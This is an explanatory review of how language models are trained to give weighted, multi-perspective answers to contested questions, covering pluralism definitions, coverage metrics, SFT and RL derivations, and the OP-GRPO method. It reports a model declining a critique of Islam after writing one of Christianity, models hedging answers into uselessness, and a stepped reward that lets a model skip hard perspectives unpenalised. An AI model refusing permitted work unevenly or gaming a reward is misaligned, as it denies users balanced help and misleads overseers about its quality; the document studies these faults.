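# Training language models to give calibrated, multi-perspective answers to contested questions

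## What a calibrated, multi-perspective answer is

A large language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the question and the text so far, and draws one of them. Developers first train the model to predict a very large amount of text, then train it further to answer questions as a useful assistant would. This further training has an obvious target when a question has a known answer, but many questions don't, such as whether the law should allow euthanasia or whether the rich should pay more tax. A good answer to such a question is multi-perspective: it sets out the main positions with the reasons for each, gives each position the weight it has among people who know the subject, and claims no more certainty than is warranted.

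At least two large developers have written something like this into their published rules, though the instructions are not training methods. In the October 2025 edition of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) tells its models to give the strongest arguments for each position and to allocate attention in proportion to each position's acceptance and evidential support. These two criteria can conflict, for example when a widely accepted position has little evidence behind it. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) tells Claude to try to represent multiple perspectives where empirical or moral consensus is lacking.

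### Which questions are contested

A contested question is one on which informed people hold different defensible positions and no accepted method settles which is right. Disagreement alone does not make a question contested. Some people deny that the Holocaust happened, but the historical question is settled.

Philosophers of education have worked on this boundary for years because teachers face it in the classroom. EdUHK's *Is there a principled exception to the epistemic criterion of controversiality?* (2025), the abstract of a seminar by Michael Hand, states what he calls the epistemic criterion. Under this criterion, teachers should present the possible answers impartially, without guiding pupils to any of them, on exactly those questions where a person can reasonably take either side. The difficult cases are questions on which the evidence decisively supports one side but political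 parties still fight over them. Diana Hess and Paula McAvoy, whom Hand cites, argue that teachers have reason enough to treat a question impartially if it appears on ballots, in courts and in party platforms. Hand's seminar considered whether such questions deserve an exception, and his *Revisited* (2025) defends the criterion against one of the objections to it.

The definition above follows the epistemic criterion, so somebody has to judge what is settled, and a developer who judges wrongly excludes a position that is still reasonable. A model that followed the political criterion instead would give both sides of a question that has one good answer. This comes close to what OpenAI calls "false neutrality", which it forbids where no valid opposing perspective exists.

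A question can also be contested without being heated. The U.S. Intellectual History Blog summarises a chapter by the philosopher of education Emily Robertson, who distinguishes disputes between experts and the public from disputes solely among experts. Disputes solely among experts lack the emotional investment and public stakes of a full controversy, but they still need a multi-perspective answer.

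Some questions are hard to answer but not contested. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025), a paper on language models and questions without consensus, gives the example of whether cranberry juice helps prevent urinary tract infections. Results are mixed, but researchers agree that a large enough trial is the way to find out. On such a question, a reader mainly needs a probability and the evidence behind it, rather than the summary of differing positions that a contested question calls for. Real questions often mix the two. For example, the contested question of whether the law should require citizens to vote involves the hard empirical question of how much a fine would raise turnout.

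### One question, three answers

Compulsory voting makes a convenient example. The numbers that follow are invented. Suppose that 60 percent of the scholars who study elections would keep voting voluntary, 30 percent would fine people who stay at home, and 10 percent would keep voting voluntary but pay those who turn out. Now someone asks a model whether the law should require citizens to vote. It might give a one-sided answer:

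> No. The right to vote includes the right to stay away, and people who come only to avoid a fine may choose carelessly. The law should leave the decision to each citizen.

It might give each position an equal third:

> Some scholars would keep voting voluntary, because the right to vote includes the right not to vote. Others would fine people who don't vote, because high turnout makes governments answer to everyone. Still others would pay voters, because a payment raises turnout without punishing anyone.

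Or it might give a weighted answer:

> About six in ten scholars of elections would keep voting voluntary, because the right to vote includes the right to stay away and reluctant voters may choose carelessly. About three in ten favour a small fine for not voting, because high turnout makes governments answer to everyone. About one in ten would pay voters instead. Evidence on turnout is relevant to the dispute but cannot determine how much the freedom to abstain is worth.

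The one-sided answer gives only the most widely held position, so its reader never learns that four in ten experts reject it. The equal-thirds answer includes every position but implies that paying voters has as much support as leaving them alone, a fault usually called false balance. Only the weighted answer shows the reader both what the positions are and how much support each one has.

### Overton, steerable and distributional pluralism

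Much of the vocabulary for judging such answers comes from *Position* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024), which distinguishes three things people might mean when they call a model pluralistic.

Overton pluralism is the aim that a single answer cover the whole range of reasonable positions. The name comes from the "Overton window" of political science, the range of ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues count a position as reasonable if it has suggestive but inconclusive evidence, or if "significant swaths of the population would agree" with it. The second criterion is looser than Hand's because it would admit popular errors, though they allow for further restrictions imposed from above.

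Steerable pluralism is the aim that a model faithfully adopt the perspective a user or developer names. A steerable model asked to answer the voting question as a defender of fines would give the best case for fines, and it would argue equally well for the other two positions if asked.

A model has distributional pluralism when its answers, over many samples, occur as often as they do in a stated population. Suppose a model is asked the voting question in a hundred separate conversations, and it argues for voluntary voting in sixty, for fines in thirty and for payments in ten. Its distribution matches the experts' exactly, but each of the hundred readers has seen a one-sided answer. This behaviour is right for simulating a survey but poor for informing a reader. The weighted answer is better understood as Overton pluralism with each position's share stated in the text. Sorensen and colleagues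 suggested a similar remedy for false balance, which was to state the support or certainty of each position, but noted that the language models of the time struggled to do it.

The usual measure for the Overton aim is coverage, the share of a reference list of positions that an answer contains. *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) drew its list from the views of 1,208 Americans. Participants wrote down their views on a pool of 60 questions, voted on one another's statements, and rated how well answers from eight models represented their views. The study grouped participants by their votes and counted a group's position as covered if its members' average rating was at least 4 out of 5. Average coverage ranged from 0.35 to 0.41. The models date from early 2025 or before, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones.

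Poole-Dayan and colleagues also computed a version of coverage that weights each position by its prevalence. On gun control they found six positions. An answer that covered only the majority view, held by about 61 percent, and a mixed view, held by about 5 percent, would score 2/6, or 0.33, on plain coverage and about 0.66 on the weighted version. Even the weighted version doesn't measure how much prominence the answer gives each position. In the voting example, the one-sided answer scores 0.33 plain and 0.60 weighted. If every group feels represented, the equal-thirds answer and the weighted answer both score 1.0 on both versions, so coverage doesn't distinguish false balance from the answer that corrects it.

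Coverage also does not penalise padding an answer with invented positions. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), a survey of the field, therefore pairs it with validity, the share of the positions in an answer that people actually hold or regard as defensible. An answer that gave all three real positions and two invented ones would have a coverage of 1.0 but a validity of 3/5.

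### Two senses of "calibrated"

Writers on this subject use "calibrated" for two different properties, and an answer can have either without the other.

An answer has calibrated weights when the prominence or share it gives each position matches that position's support in a stated group. The group must be named because experts and the general public often divide differently. Total variation distance, which Wu and Bodhwani list among the common choices for measuring the error, is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of shares. The distance from the 60/30/10 split is 0.40 for the one-sided answer, about 0.27 for equal thirds and zero for the weighted answer.

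A model has calibrated confidence when its claims turn out true about as often as its stated probabilities imply, so that about four in five of the claims it makes at 80 percent are true. This requires claims that somebody can eventually check, such as "a fine would raise turnout by at least five points" or "about six in ten scholars would keep voting voluntary". No accepted method settles whether voting should be voluntary, so this sense of calibration doesn't apply to that claim. The 60 percent in the weighted answer describes opinion, and a model that read it as a 60 percent chance that the majority is correct would confuse the two senses. Anthropic's phrase "calibrated uncertainty across ethical and metaethical positions" fits neither sense neatly, because it doesn't refer to how many people hold each position and there are no outcomes to check it against.

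The standard tool for eliciting honest confidence is a proper scoring rule, a score whose expected value is best when the stated probabilities are the true ones. The Brier score is an example. It is the squared gap between the stated probability p and the outcome, counted as 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, and lower is better. If the claim is true with probability q, the expected score works out as

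(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

and only p = q makes this as small as possible. Dropping the square spoils the property. With the plain absolute gap, a forecaster who believes a claim at 60 percent gets the best expected score by announcing 100 percent. A score that looks reasonable can in this way teach overconfidence.

### Two ways to train

Supervised fine-tuning, or SFT, works by imitation. Someone writes or collects demonstrations, which are example answers, and training raises the probability that the model gives to each of their tokens. For a question x and a demonstration with tokens y₁ to yₙ, the quantity that training reduces is

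SFT loss = − [ log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁) ]

where p is the model's probability for a token given everything before it. The loss is low when the model finds the demonstration unsurprising.

Reinforcement learning, or RL, works on answers that the model writes itself. A scorer gives each answer a number, the reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The scorer is often a reward model, which developers train on human ratings, or another language model acting as a judge. Training increases

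RL objective = (average reward of the model's answers) − β · KL(p ‖ p₀)

where p is the model in training, p₀ is the model it started from, and β sets the price of moving away from that start. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

KL(P ‖ Q) = sum over all y of P(y) · log( P(y) / Q(y) )

KL divergence is zero when P and Q are the same, and it depends on the order of P and Q. Let P be the expert split of 60/30/10, and let Q assign all its probability to voluntary voting. KL(P ‖ Q) is infinite, because Q gives zero probability to answers that have positive probability under P. In the other order, KL(Q ‖ P) is log(1/0.6), about 0.51.

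The order of the two distributions in the KL divergence matters because the two methods use opposite orders. Reducing the SFT loss over many demonstrations reduces KL(demonstrations ‖ model), which heavily penalizes a model for ruling out anything its examples contain. If each demonstration is an essay in which an expert argues for one position, the model that imitates them best argues for the three positions 60, 30 and 10 percent of the time, which is distributional pluralism. SFT produces weighted answers only if the demonstrations are weighted answers.

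The RL penalty, KL(model ‖ starting model), increases little when the model drops a position. Suppose a model starts with those 60/30/10 frequencies and the scorer gives essays for voluntary voting one point more than the rest. With β at 0.5, the objective is highest when the model argues for voluntary voting about 92 percent of the time. The same objective would favour weighted answers if the scorer gave those higher scores, so the result depends almost entirely on the scorer. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* found that language models that wrote balanced answers took definite stances when they served as judges, which is some cause for concern.

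Either method can change all of a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, or only a few. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. It adds the product of two thin tables, B and A, to a large table of original parameters, W, so that the model computes with W + BA. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, B is 4,096 by 16 and A is 16 by 4,096, LoRA trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

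### Three views of what the training needs

One view is that demonstrations are enough, because a model trained on so much argument already contains the various positions and needs good examples only to learn to present them together. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* lends this some support. It re-examined reports that training models as assistants makes their answers less diverse, and found that much of the apparent loss came from longer answers, each combining content that the model had spread over several samples before that training. Prompting alone produced a similar shift.

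Others argue that rewards are needed. The SFT loss is summed over tokens, so a wrong "six in ten" is one small error among hundreds of tokens, whereas a scorer can lower the score of the whole answer for a missing position or an incorrect share. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) uses rewards, arguing that training a model to converge on one answer risks privileging some perspectives and excluding others.

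The remaining view is that the choice between examples and rewards matters less than the signal the teacher supplies. A reward is one number for a whole answer, whereas a teacher model can supply a probability for every token. In on-policy distillation, this includes the tokens of answers the student wrote. But if the teacher supplies wrong weights, the student will copy them. Much of the evidence for this view comes from mathematics, where answers can be checked, and very little comes from questions like the one about voting.

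## The case for teaching by demonstration

The main attraction of imitation is its predictable result. A developer who can write the answer they want can show it to the model, and the SFT loss is lowest when the model gives that answer. Imitation needs no scorer, so there are no scoring mistakes for the model to exploit. Imitation also preserves minority positions, as the compulsory voting example showed, and a short derivation explains why.

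### Why imitation preserves disagreement

Take a single question. Let P(y) be the share of demonstrations that give answer y, and Q(y) the probability that the model gives it. The token losses add up to the log probability of the whole answer, so the SFT loss on one demonstration is −log Q(y). Its average over the demonstrations is the cross-entropy of P and Q:

H(P, Q) = − Σ P(y) · log Q(y)

Subtracting and adding Σ P(y) · log P(y) splits this into two parts:

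H(P, Q) = − Σ P(y) · log P(y) + Σ P(y) · log( P(y) / Q(y) ) = H(P) + KL(P ‖ Q)

H(P) is the entropy of the demonstrations, a measure of how varied they are, and training cannot change it. That leaves the KL divergence, which is never negative. To see this, use the fact that log t is at most t − 1:

−KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) · log( Q(y) / P(y) ) ≤ Σ P(y) · ( Q(y) / P(y) − 1 ) ≤ 1 − 1 = 0

Equality holds only when Q and P are the same, so the average loss is lowest when the model reproduces the distribution of its demonstrations.

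Suppose the demonstrations for the compulsory voting question are essays that each argue for one position, in the experts' proportions of 60/30/10. With natural logarithms, the average loss for four possible models is:

| Model's shares (voluntary / fines / payments) | Average loss | Excess over the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 60 / 30 / 10 | 0.898 | 0 |
| equal thirds | 1.099 | 0.201 |
| 92 / 6 / 2 | 1.285 | 0.387 |
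| 100 / 0 / 0 | infinite | infinite |

The reward example in the previous section produced roughly the 92/6/2 model. Imitation would lower that model's 92% probability for voluntary voting. In the simplest case, where the model has one adjustable score per position, each essay for voluntary voting raises that position's score in proportion to 1 − q, where q is the position's current probability, and every other essay lowers it in proportion to q. At q = 0.92, the average upward push is 0.6 × 0.08, or about 0.05, and the average downward push is 0.4 × 0.92, or about 0.37. They balance only at q = 0.6, where both are 0.24.

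This result depends on the model being flexible enough to match the shares and on training stopping before the model memorises the demonstrations. Most training sets contain one demonstration per question. A model trained on the same set many times can learn which essay belongs to which question. Its training loss then keeps falling while its shares on new questions get worse.

### One view per answer, or all of them in one

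The argument for imitation can mislead because the derivation holds whatever the individual answers contain. The voting question could have a fourth possible answer, a weighted one that sets out all three positions with their shares. If every demonstration is a one-sided essay, the weighted answer has a share of zero in P, and the loss is lowest when the model never gives it.

If the model initially gives the weighted answer 40 percent of the time and divides the other 60 percent among one-sided essays in the right proportions, its average loss exceeds the minimum by log(1/0.6), about 0.51. Training removes that excess by eliminating the weighted answer. A developer who collected sincere essays from a perfectly representative panel of experts would therefore train the model to stop giving the weighted answers they wanted.

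If the demonstrations are weighted answers, each one describes the disagreement, and the derivation applies to the wording of that description. If half the demonstrations put support for voluntary voting at "six in ten" and half at "seven in ten", the best imitator writes each figure half the time.

*From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* offers some evidence of the difference. It put 434 controversial yes-or-no questions to versions of Llama 2 7B, a small model Meta released in 2023, and used GPT-4 to sort five answers to each question by stance. The version without assistant training mostly answered yes or no, as expected of a model trained on texts that tend to argue one side at a time. Most of the chat version's answers presented both sides. But Meta trained the chat version with rewards as well as demonstrations, so the comparison cannot show that demonstrations caused the difference.

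Wu and Bodhwani therefore treat covering the positions and matching their shares as separate claims that need separate evidence. The experiments that follow all concern matching shares.

### How closely models can fit disagreement

The simplest test is classification, where a model picks a label from a short list. People who label data often disagree, and researchers usually keep only the majority's label. Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, compared training on the majority's label with training on the full distribution of labels. They used 3,113 pairs of sentences with 100 judgments each on whether one sentence follows from the other, 3,700 texts with about seven politeness ratings each, and 1,103 photographs with 50 labels each. They kept a pretrained model fixed, trained a small network on top of it, and repeated each comparison with ten random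 seeds.

Training on the full split brought the model closer to the annotators. KL(annotators ‖ model) fell from 0.367 to 0.319 on the sentence pairs, from 0.430 to 0.361 on politeness and from 0.596 to 0.406 on the photographs. These reductions of 13, 16 and 32 percent average about 20 percent, although the abstract gives the average as 32 percent. Accuracy at predicting the majority label did not fall, and on the sentence pairs it rose from 51.8 to 55.3 percent. The model's uncertainty also matched human disagreement more closely, although the correlation on the sentence pairs was still only 0.28, up from 0.13.

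Singh and colleagues exaggerate the contrast with other methods in one claim, that for a 60/30/10 split the reverse order, KL(model ‖ annotators), is smallest at 100/0/0. This is wrong for a model free to take any shares, because the reverse divergence is 0.51 at 100/0/0 and zero when the model's shares match the annotators'. The two orders lead to different results only when something else, such as a reward or a model too limited to fit the split, keeps the shares from matching.

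They argue more broadly that when annotators legitimately disagree, the split of labels is the correct target, not a noisy measurement of one right label. This is plausible for contested questions, but on a settled question the same training would teach the model to repeat a common error as often as annotators make it.

Opinion surveys are closer to contested questions. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, took 3,229 multiple-choice questions from the Pew Research Center's surveys of Americans and calculated how each of 22 groups, such as Republicans or college graduates, had answered them. They gave the model a group and a question and trained it with LoRA to reduce KL(survey ‖ model) over the answer options. They tested it mainly on OpinionQA, about 500 contentious questions from Pew surveys that they had left out of training.

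The researchers scored the models by Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has to move, and how far along the ordered options, to turn the model's distribution of answers into the survey's. Spreading probability evenly over the options scores 0.178, and a fresh sample of the same respondents would score about 0.031. Llama-2-7B scored 0.173, barely better than an even spread, when the researchers only told it which group to answer for. After training it scored 0.106. Llama-3-70B, which is ten times larger, went from 0.138 to 0.094. Across the four models tested, the reductions on OpinionQA work out to 32 to 40 percent, a little short of the 46 percent the paper claims. On 133 questions from the General Social Survey, which a different institution runs, Llama-2-7B went from 0.206 to 0.121.

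One comparison in the paper is close to a direct test of the derivation. Suh and colleagues also trained Llama-2-7B on single answers, repeating each option as often as people had chosen it. With 100 copies per question it scored 0.107, almost the same as the 0.106 from training on the shares themselves. When they trained it on the most popular answer only, it scored 0.163 and had learned little about the spread of opinion. So a model can recover the shares from many one-sided examples, provided that they occur in the right proportions. (Training on the shares themselves is a small-scale version of copying a teacher model's probabilities.)

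The trained model's predictions also changed with the group in the prompt, and the changes resembled the real differences between groups. This matters for calibrated weights, but the groups are all sections of the American public, and a survey of the public doesn't measure expert opinion.

In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) tried the same kind of training on a much wider mix of more than 90 tasks with many acceptable outputs, including survey answers, individual preferences, poems and draws from random distributions. Each training sequence gives a task description, then several outputs in random order, and the loss counts only the outputs. They trained on the data only once, because cross-entropy gives good estimates of a distribution only until the model starts to memorise the samples.

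They trained three models of 8 to 14 billion parameters and tested them on seven datasets from sources outside the training set, for a total of 21 comparisons. The trained models matched the target distribution better than their pretrained-only versions in 10 comparisons, equally well in 10 and worse in one. On one set of international survey questions, training reduced the error of Google's gemma-3-12b from 0.094 to 0.077. Google's own assistant version of the model had an error of 0.270 on the same questions. Overall, the developers' assistant versions had a larger error than the pretrained models in 20 of the 21 comparisons.

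Developers use demonstrations as well as rewards to build assistant versions. Most of these demonstrations give a single good answer, and a model that imitates such answers will concentrate its probability, so those last figures don't show that imitation works better than rewards. Sorensen and colleagues do show that ordinary likelihood training can improve on pretraining, which already trains a model to match distributions. But neither their tests nor those on surveys and labels required a model to write the shares into a prose answer. The case for teaching that step by demonstration rests on the derivation and on the general success of SFT at teaching a format.

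### Objections to relying on demonstrations

People who write demonstrations have leanings, and by the derivation, a model that imitates them well will learn those leanings. If the true split is 60/30/10 and the demonstrations imply 80/15/5, the model ends at 80/15/5, a total variation distance of 0.20 from the truth. More demonstrations from the same writers would not correct this, because the model would only match their split more closely.

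Current models have political leanings. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, had 7,434 Americans state their own positions on controversial issues and rate answers from five models. The default answers of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama won more approval from the liberal side on average, while Grok's did not. The study did not trace this pattern to demonstrations, and it could equally come from pretraining or from the people who rate answers during RL.

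Demonstrations can be inspected before training starts. An editor can count how often each position comes first, compare the stated support for each position with a survey, and ask someone who holds the minority position whether the answer includes its best argument. Raters' leanings are harder to find once a reward model has learned them. However, the inspection works only where the true level of support is known, and on many questions nobody has surveyed the experts.

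The model may also copy the form of a balanced answer without its substance. Phrases like "supporters argue" and "critics reply" appear in every demonstration, while the best argument for paying voters may appear in only one, so the model gets far more training on the phrases. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites earlier findings that SFT mainly changes stylistic tokens, and that forcing new knowledge into a model at this stage makes it fabricate more. *RLKD* (2025) cites findings that, in mathematics and other reasoning tasks, student models copy the look of a teacher's reasoning without understanding it, and can reach correct answers after many incorrect steps.

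Two recent studies looked for this gap in political answers. *The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) found that the assistant version of Llama 3.1 8B gave balanced text on every political prompt but kept the internal structure that separates Republican from Democratic language. This alone is not very damning, because a model needs to represent how partisans talk to describe their positions.

Evidence from models' behaviour is more troubling. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used identical requests to ask models for the case for and the case against each of two paired topics, such as socialism and capitalism. In one example, GPT-5.5 wrote a long critique of Christianity but declined to write an equivalent one of Islam, offering a narrower critique of specific practices instead. A language model then judged how evenly the two answers in each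 pair treated their subjects. Seven leading models scored between 25 and 47 percent, where 100 percent would mean no detectable asymmetry.

Phan and colleagues also describe two ways a model can look consistent without being fair. It can hedge every answer until none is useful, or adopt whatever slant suits each request. Careless demonstrations could easily teach the model to hedge, since a hedged answer can be given on any topic.

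None of these political results isolates the effect of imitation, because Meta trained the Llama model on preferences as well as demonstrations, and the leading models have had a lot of RL. The form of a balanced answer also has some value. Stray and colleagues prompted GPT-5.4 to write one short paragraph for each side and a closing sentence that acknowledged reasonable disagreement. Across 20 issues, the two sides' average approval of these answers differed by less than 5 percent, and was less than 10 percent below their approval of answers that took only their own side. SFT should be able to teach such a simple template easily. But approval is a lenient test, because readers may not notice that an argument is missing. Two equal paragraphs also create false balance when opinion divides 90 to 10.

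Good demonstrations are also hard to write, because the writer of a weighted answer has to know the main positions, the best reasons for each, and roughly how many experts hold each one. These collections are therefore small; one set of neutral answers, discussed later, has only 300 examples. How much the small size matters depends on what the examples are supposed to teach. Under the superficial alignment hypothesis, which *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) sets out, a model learns almost all its knowledge in pretraining, and later training only selects the format in which it answers. If that is right, a few hundred examples might be enough. Critics of the hypothesis have found many tasks on which performance keeps improving with much more training.

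The experiments on distributions give the critics some support. Suh and colleagues got 72 to 78 percent of their improvement from a quarter of their data, but that quarter was almost 18,000 pairs of group and question. In the *Spectrum Tuning* experiments, Sorensen and colleagues lost the gain in distribution matching when they cut the data to a tenth, about 3,900 sequences. The average error was 0.086, against 0.083 for the pretrained models and 0.069 with all the data. A few hundred essays can probably teach a model the format of a weighted answer, but are unlikely to teach it the weights on questions they don't cover. Surveys could supply some of the missing weights, since polling organisations have already paid for them. Singh and colleagues concede that data with several annotators per item is scarce and usually costs more, though they saw gains with fewer than seven annotators.

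Even with unlimited money, the model would be limited by the people it imitates. *What Broke &amp; Why* (2026), a practical account of RL training, argues that imitation can teach anything people can demonstrate but nothing they can only judge. For example, a reader may notice that an answer treats the minority position unfairly but be unable to write a better one. This matters less for contested questions than for difficult mathematics, because a team of specialists with survey data and enough time can usually write a good answer. Errors in the demonstrations are a more immediate danger. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites evidence from reasoning tasks that student models learn from demonstrations despite factual errors, and that they can overfit to a particular teacher's flaws.

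The hardest objection to answer is that SFT cannot make use of bad answers. If a developer has a thousand equal-thirds answers that experts have marked as false balance, SFT cannot train against them, because its loss has no term for answers to avoid. Raising the probability of a good answer does lower the probability of the others, since probabilities sum to one, but it does so regardless of how bad they are. In the simple model with one score per answer, two equally probable answers get the same downward push, even if one has a small mistake in the shares and the other leaves out two positions.

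A developer can fix some of the thousand answers, for instance by adding the correct shares, or can put a faulty answer in the prompt and demonstrate how to correct it. Both methods require more writing, and neither addresses the mistakes the model makes after training unless somebody keeps collecting and correcting its answers.

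## The case for rewarding good answers

A developer can use bad answers that show false balance to train a reward model to recognise it, and RL will then make the fault less common. Advocates of rewards also argue that judging an answer is easier than writing one, and that training works better when it uses a model's own mistakes than when it uses someone else's good examples.

### Why judging can be easier than writing

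A sudoku may take an hour to solve but only a minute to check. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) applies this difference to language models. A function that checks answers is often simpler than one that produces them, so it should take fewer examples to learn. A developer with a limited number of human judgments might therefore get better results by training a reward model on them, then using RL to find answers that score well, than by training the language model directly on the best answers.

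This argument depends on judging answers being simpler than writing them. A reward model contains no more information about good answers than the ratings it learned from, and the answers sampled during RL add none. So if judging were as complicated as writing, using a reward model would in principle gain nothing.

On contested questions, how much easier it is to judge an answer than to write one depends on the kind of fault. A specialist who reads an answer on compulsory voting will notice at once if it leaves out fines. She will also notice a weak argument for fines, even if a better one would take her an hour to write. But she needs a survey to check a figure such as "six in ten", and without it she knows no more than the writer did.

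*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) tested rewards on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. Its reward came from comparing pairs of answers against a rubric, a written list of criteria. The trained models beat their own starting versions in 54.6 percent of comparisons at 0.6 billion parameters and in 75.2 percent at 14 billion, where 50 percent means no improvement. Giving each answer an absolute score instead of comparing pairs lowered the win rate on a fiction benchmark. Judging fiction differs from judging an account of a political dispute, because the second requires knowing what people actually believe, while a story can be assessed from its text alone.

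### What a bad answer teaches

Take the simple model from the previous section, with one adjustable score per answer. Let q(y) be the current probability of answer y, R(y) its reward, and R̄ the average reward over all the model's answers. Leaving out the KL penalty, RL changes the score of each answer in proportion to

q(y) · ( R(y) − R̄ )

so an answer becomes more likely if it beats the model's own average and less likely if it doesn't. Suppose the model gives three answers to the voting question, with invented rewards that average 0.6. The last column shows the effect of SFT on one demonstration of the correct weighted answer.

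| Answer | Probability | Reward | Push from RL | Push from SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| weighted, correct shares | 0.2 | 1.0 | +0.08 | +0.80 |
| weighted, shares slightly wrong | 0.4 | 0.8 | +0.08 | −0.40 |
| one-sided | 0.4 | 0.2 | −0.16 | −0.40 |

Unlike SFT, RL at first makes only the one-sided answer less likely, and the slightly wrong answer becomes more likely because its reward is above average. Once the average reward passes 0.8, the slightly wrong answer starts to become less likely too.

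The table also shows a weakness of RL, which pushes the model towards the correct answer only a tenth as strongly as SFT does. If the model never wrote the correct answer, q(y) would be zero and RL would not push towards it at all. Developers therefore usually begin with some SFT. In *What Broke & Why*, a search agent needed SFT before its outputs were well-formed enough to grade in RL.

Training on the model's own answers has another advantage. SFT trains a model to continue text that an expert wrote, but in use the model has to continue its own. If it has opened by calling one position the only serious one, the demonstrations may not show how to recover, because no expert would have begun that way. RL scores whole answers that the model wrote, so it also gives feedback on those with bad openings.

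An example from mathematics shows the limits of imitation alone. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), models had to produce an object that refutes a mathematical claim, or answer that they had none. A model trained only by supervised fine-tuning learned what a counterexample looks like, but confidently offered objects that failed the check. The reward design also mattered. The model learned to abstain when unsure if a wrong object and "none" earned the same score. But when partly correct objects earned partial credit, guessing scored better than abstaining, and the model's calibration got worse.

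### How OP-GRPO scores an answer

The most direct attempt to reward multi-perspective answers is OP-GRPO (Overton Pluralistic Group Relative Policy Optimization), which Fu, Son and Bogunovic present in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*. OP-GRPO scores an answer mainly by how many perspectives from a reference list the answer covers.

The lists come from ValuePrism, a dataset that Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Value Kaleidoscope*. They collected 31,000 everyday situations that people had typed into an online demo, such as telling a lie to protect a friend's feelings. GPT-4 then wrote 218,000 values, rights and duties that bear on them. (Fu and colleagues mistakenly give 218,000 as the number of situations.)

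Fu and colleagues turned each value, right or duty into a sentence with its name and a short explanation. More than half of the lists contained at least one perspective that repeated another. They removed the repeats using a similarity filter and then three votes from Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba. They discarded lists with one or two perspectives left. For lists with three or four, they had Qwen3-14B write more perspectives, and human annotators reviewed these additions. The resulting dataset, OP-V2, has 30,781 situations with at least five perspectives each.

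Training began with SFT on 16,000 answers that Qwen3-14B had generated from these lists. Each answer has a prose summary for the reader and a list of perspectives between a pair of tags. The list is for the scorer, which needs a regular format to work reliably.

To compute coverage, the scorer has to recognise when a perspective in the answer means the same as one in the reference list. Fu and colleagues used a small model that turns each sentence into a vector, so that the angle between two vectors measures how similar the sentences are. They fine-tuned it on 15,328 triplets, each made of a sentence, a redundant version of it and a sentence with a different meaning. Training moves the vectors of the first two closer together and the vector of the third further away.

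The scorer then matches perspectives one to one. It takes the most similar pair, accepts it if the similarity is at least 0.70, removes both sentences and repeats until no acceptable pair remains. Suppose an answer on compulsory voting includes "people should be free to stay at home" and "the state should not force anyone to the polls". Both resemble a reference about freedom, but only one can be matched with it. In a test on paraphrased references, this method made every match correctly in 94 percent of examples. The team also tried four small language models as judges, and the best reached 82 percent and took about 16 times as long.

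The reward adds three terms:

reward = 1.5 × coverage + 0.3 × uniqueness + format

Coverage is the share of references that the answer matches. Uniqueness is the number of distinct perspectives in the answer divided by the number listed. The format term gives up to 0.2 for using the tags, following the sentence template and naming the listed perspectives again in the summary. Near-duplicate lines reduce this term by 0.2, but not below zero.

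Suppose an answer matches 4 of 5 references, lists 6 perspectives of which 5 are distinct, and earns full format marks. Its reward is

1.5 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.83 + 0.2 = 1.65

In training, Fu and colleagues replaced the first two terms with step functions to make the reward less sensitive to small changes in similarity. Coverage of 0.8 or more adds the full 1.5, and uniqueness between 0.8 and 1 adds 0.2, so the same answer scores 1.9. If its two overlapping perspectives also trigger the penalty for near-duplicate lines, it scores 1.7.

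Because the score rises in steps, an answer that matches four of five references gains nothing by matching the fifth, and an answer can omit two of ten without lowering its score. The score is the same whichever references are missing, so the model can leave out the ones that are hardest for it to write about.

### From scores to training

GRPO, the RL method behind the name, compares answers to the same question with one another. The model writes a group of answers, the scorer gives each a reward, and each answer receives an advantage:

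advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If four answers score 1.9, 1.5, 1.5 and 1.1, the mean is 1.5 and the standard deviation about 0.28, so their advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Training raises the probability of every token in the first answer and lowers that of every token in the last. A clipping rule limits how far one update can move a token's probability, and the usual KL penalty applies.

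Comparing answers within a group corrects for the difficulty of the question, since a reward of 1.5 may be excellent on one question and poor on another. It also means that the model learns nothing from a group whose answers all earn the same reward.

GRPO gives every token of an answer the same advantage, so a good paragraph in a bad answer loses probability along with the rest. *Demystifying OPD* (2026) lists this among GRPO's main limitations, because one reward for the whole answer gives little guidance on where the mistake was. The noise should average out, but only over many groups of answers.

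### What the training achieved

Fu and colleagues measured coverage on held-out OP-V2 situations with a different kind of model, one trained to judge whether one text implies another. The score is the average probability, times 100, that the answer implies a reference perspective. The main results for Qwen3-8B, with GPT-5.4 for comparison, were:

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, asked only to analyse the topic | 21.0 |
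| Qwen3-8B, asked for several perspectives | 27.3 |
| GPT-5.4, asked for several perspectives | 39.2 |
| Qwen3-8B after OP-GRPO | 47.2 |

The trained model did best with short reference lists, scoring 57.8 with five references and 41.2 with ten. GPT-5.4 also judged answers by usual standards such as clarity and depth, rating the trained model's answers 4.73 out of 5 on average and its own 4.58.

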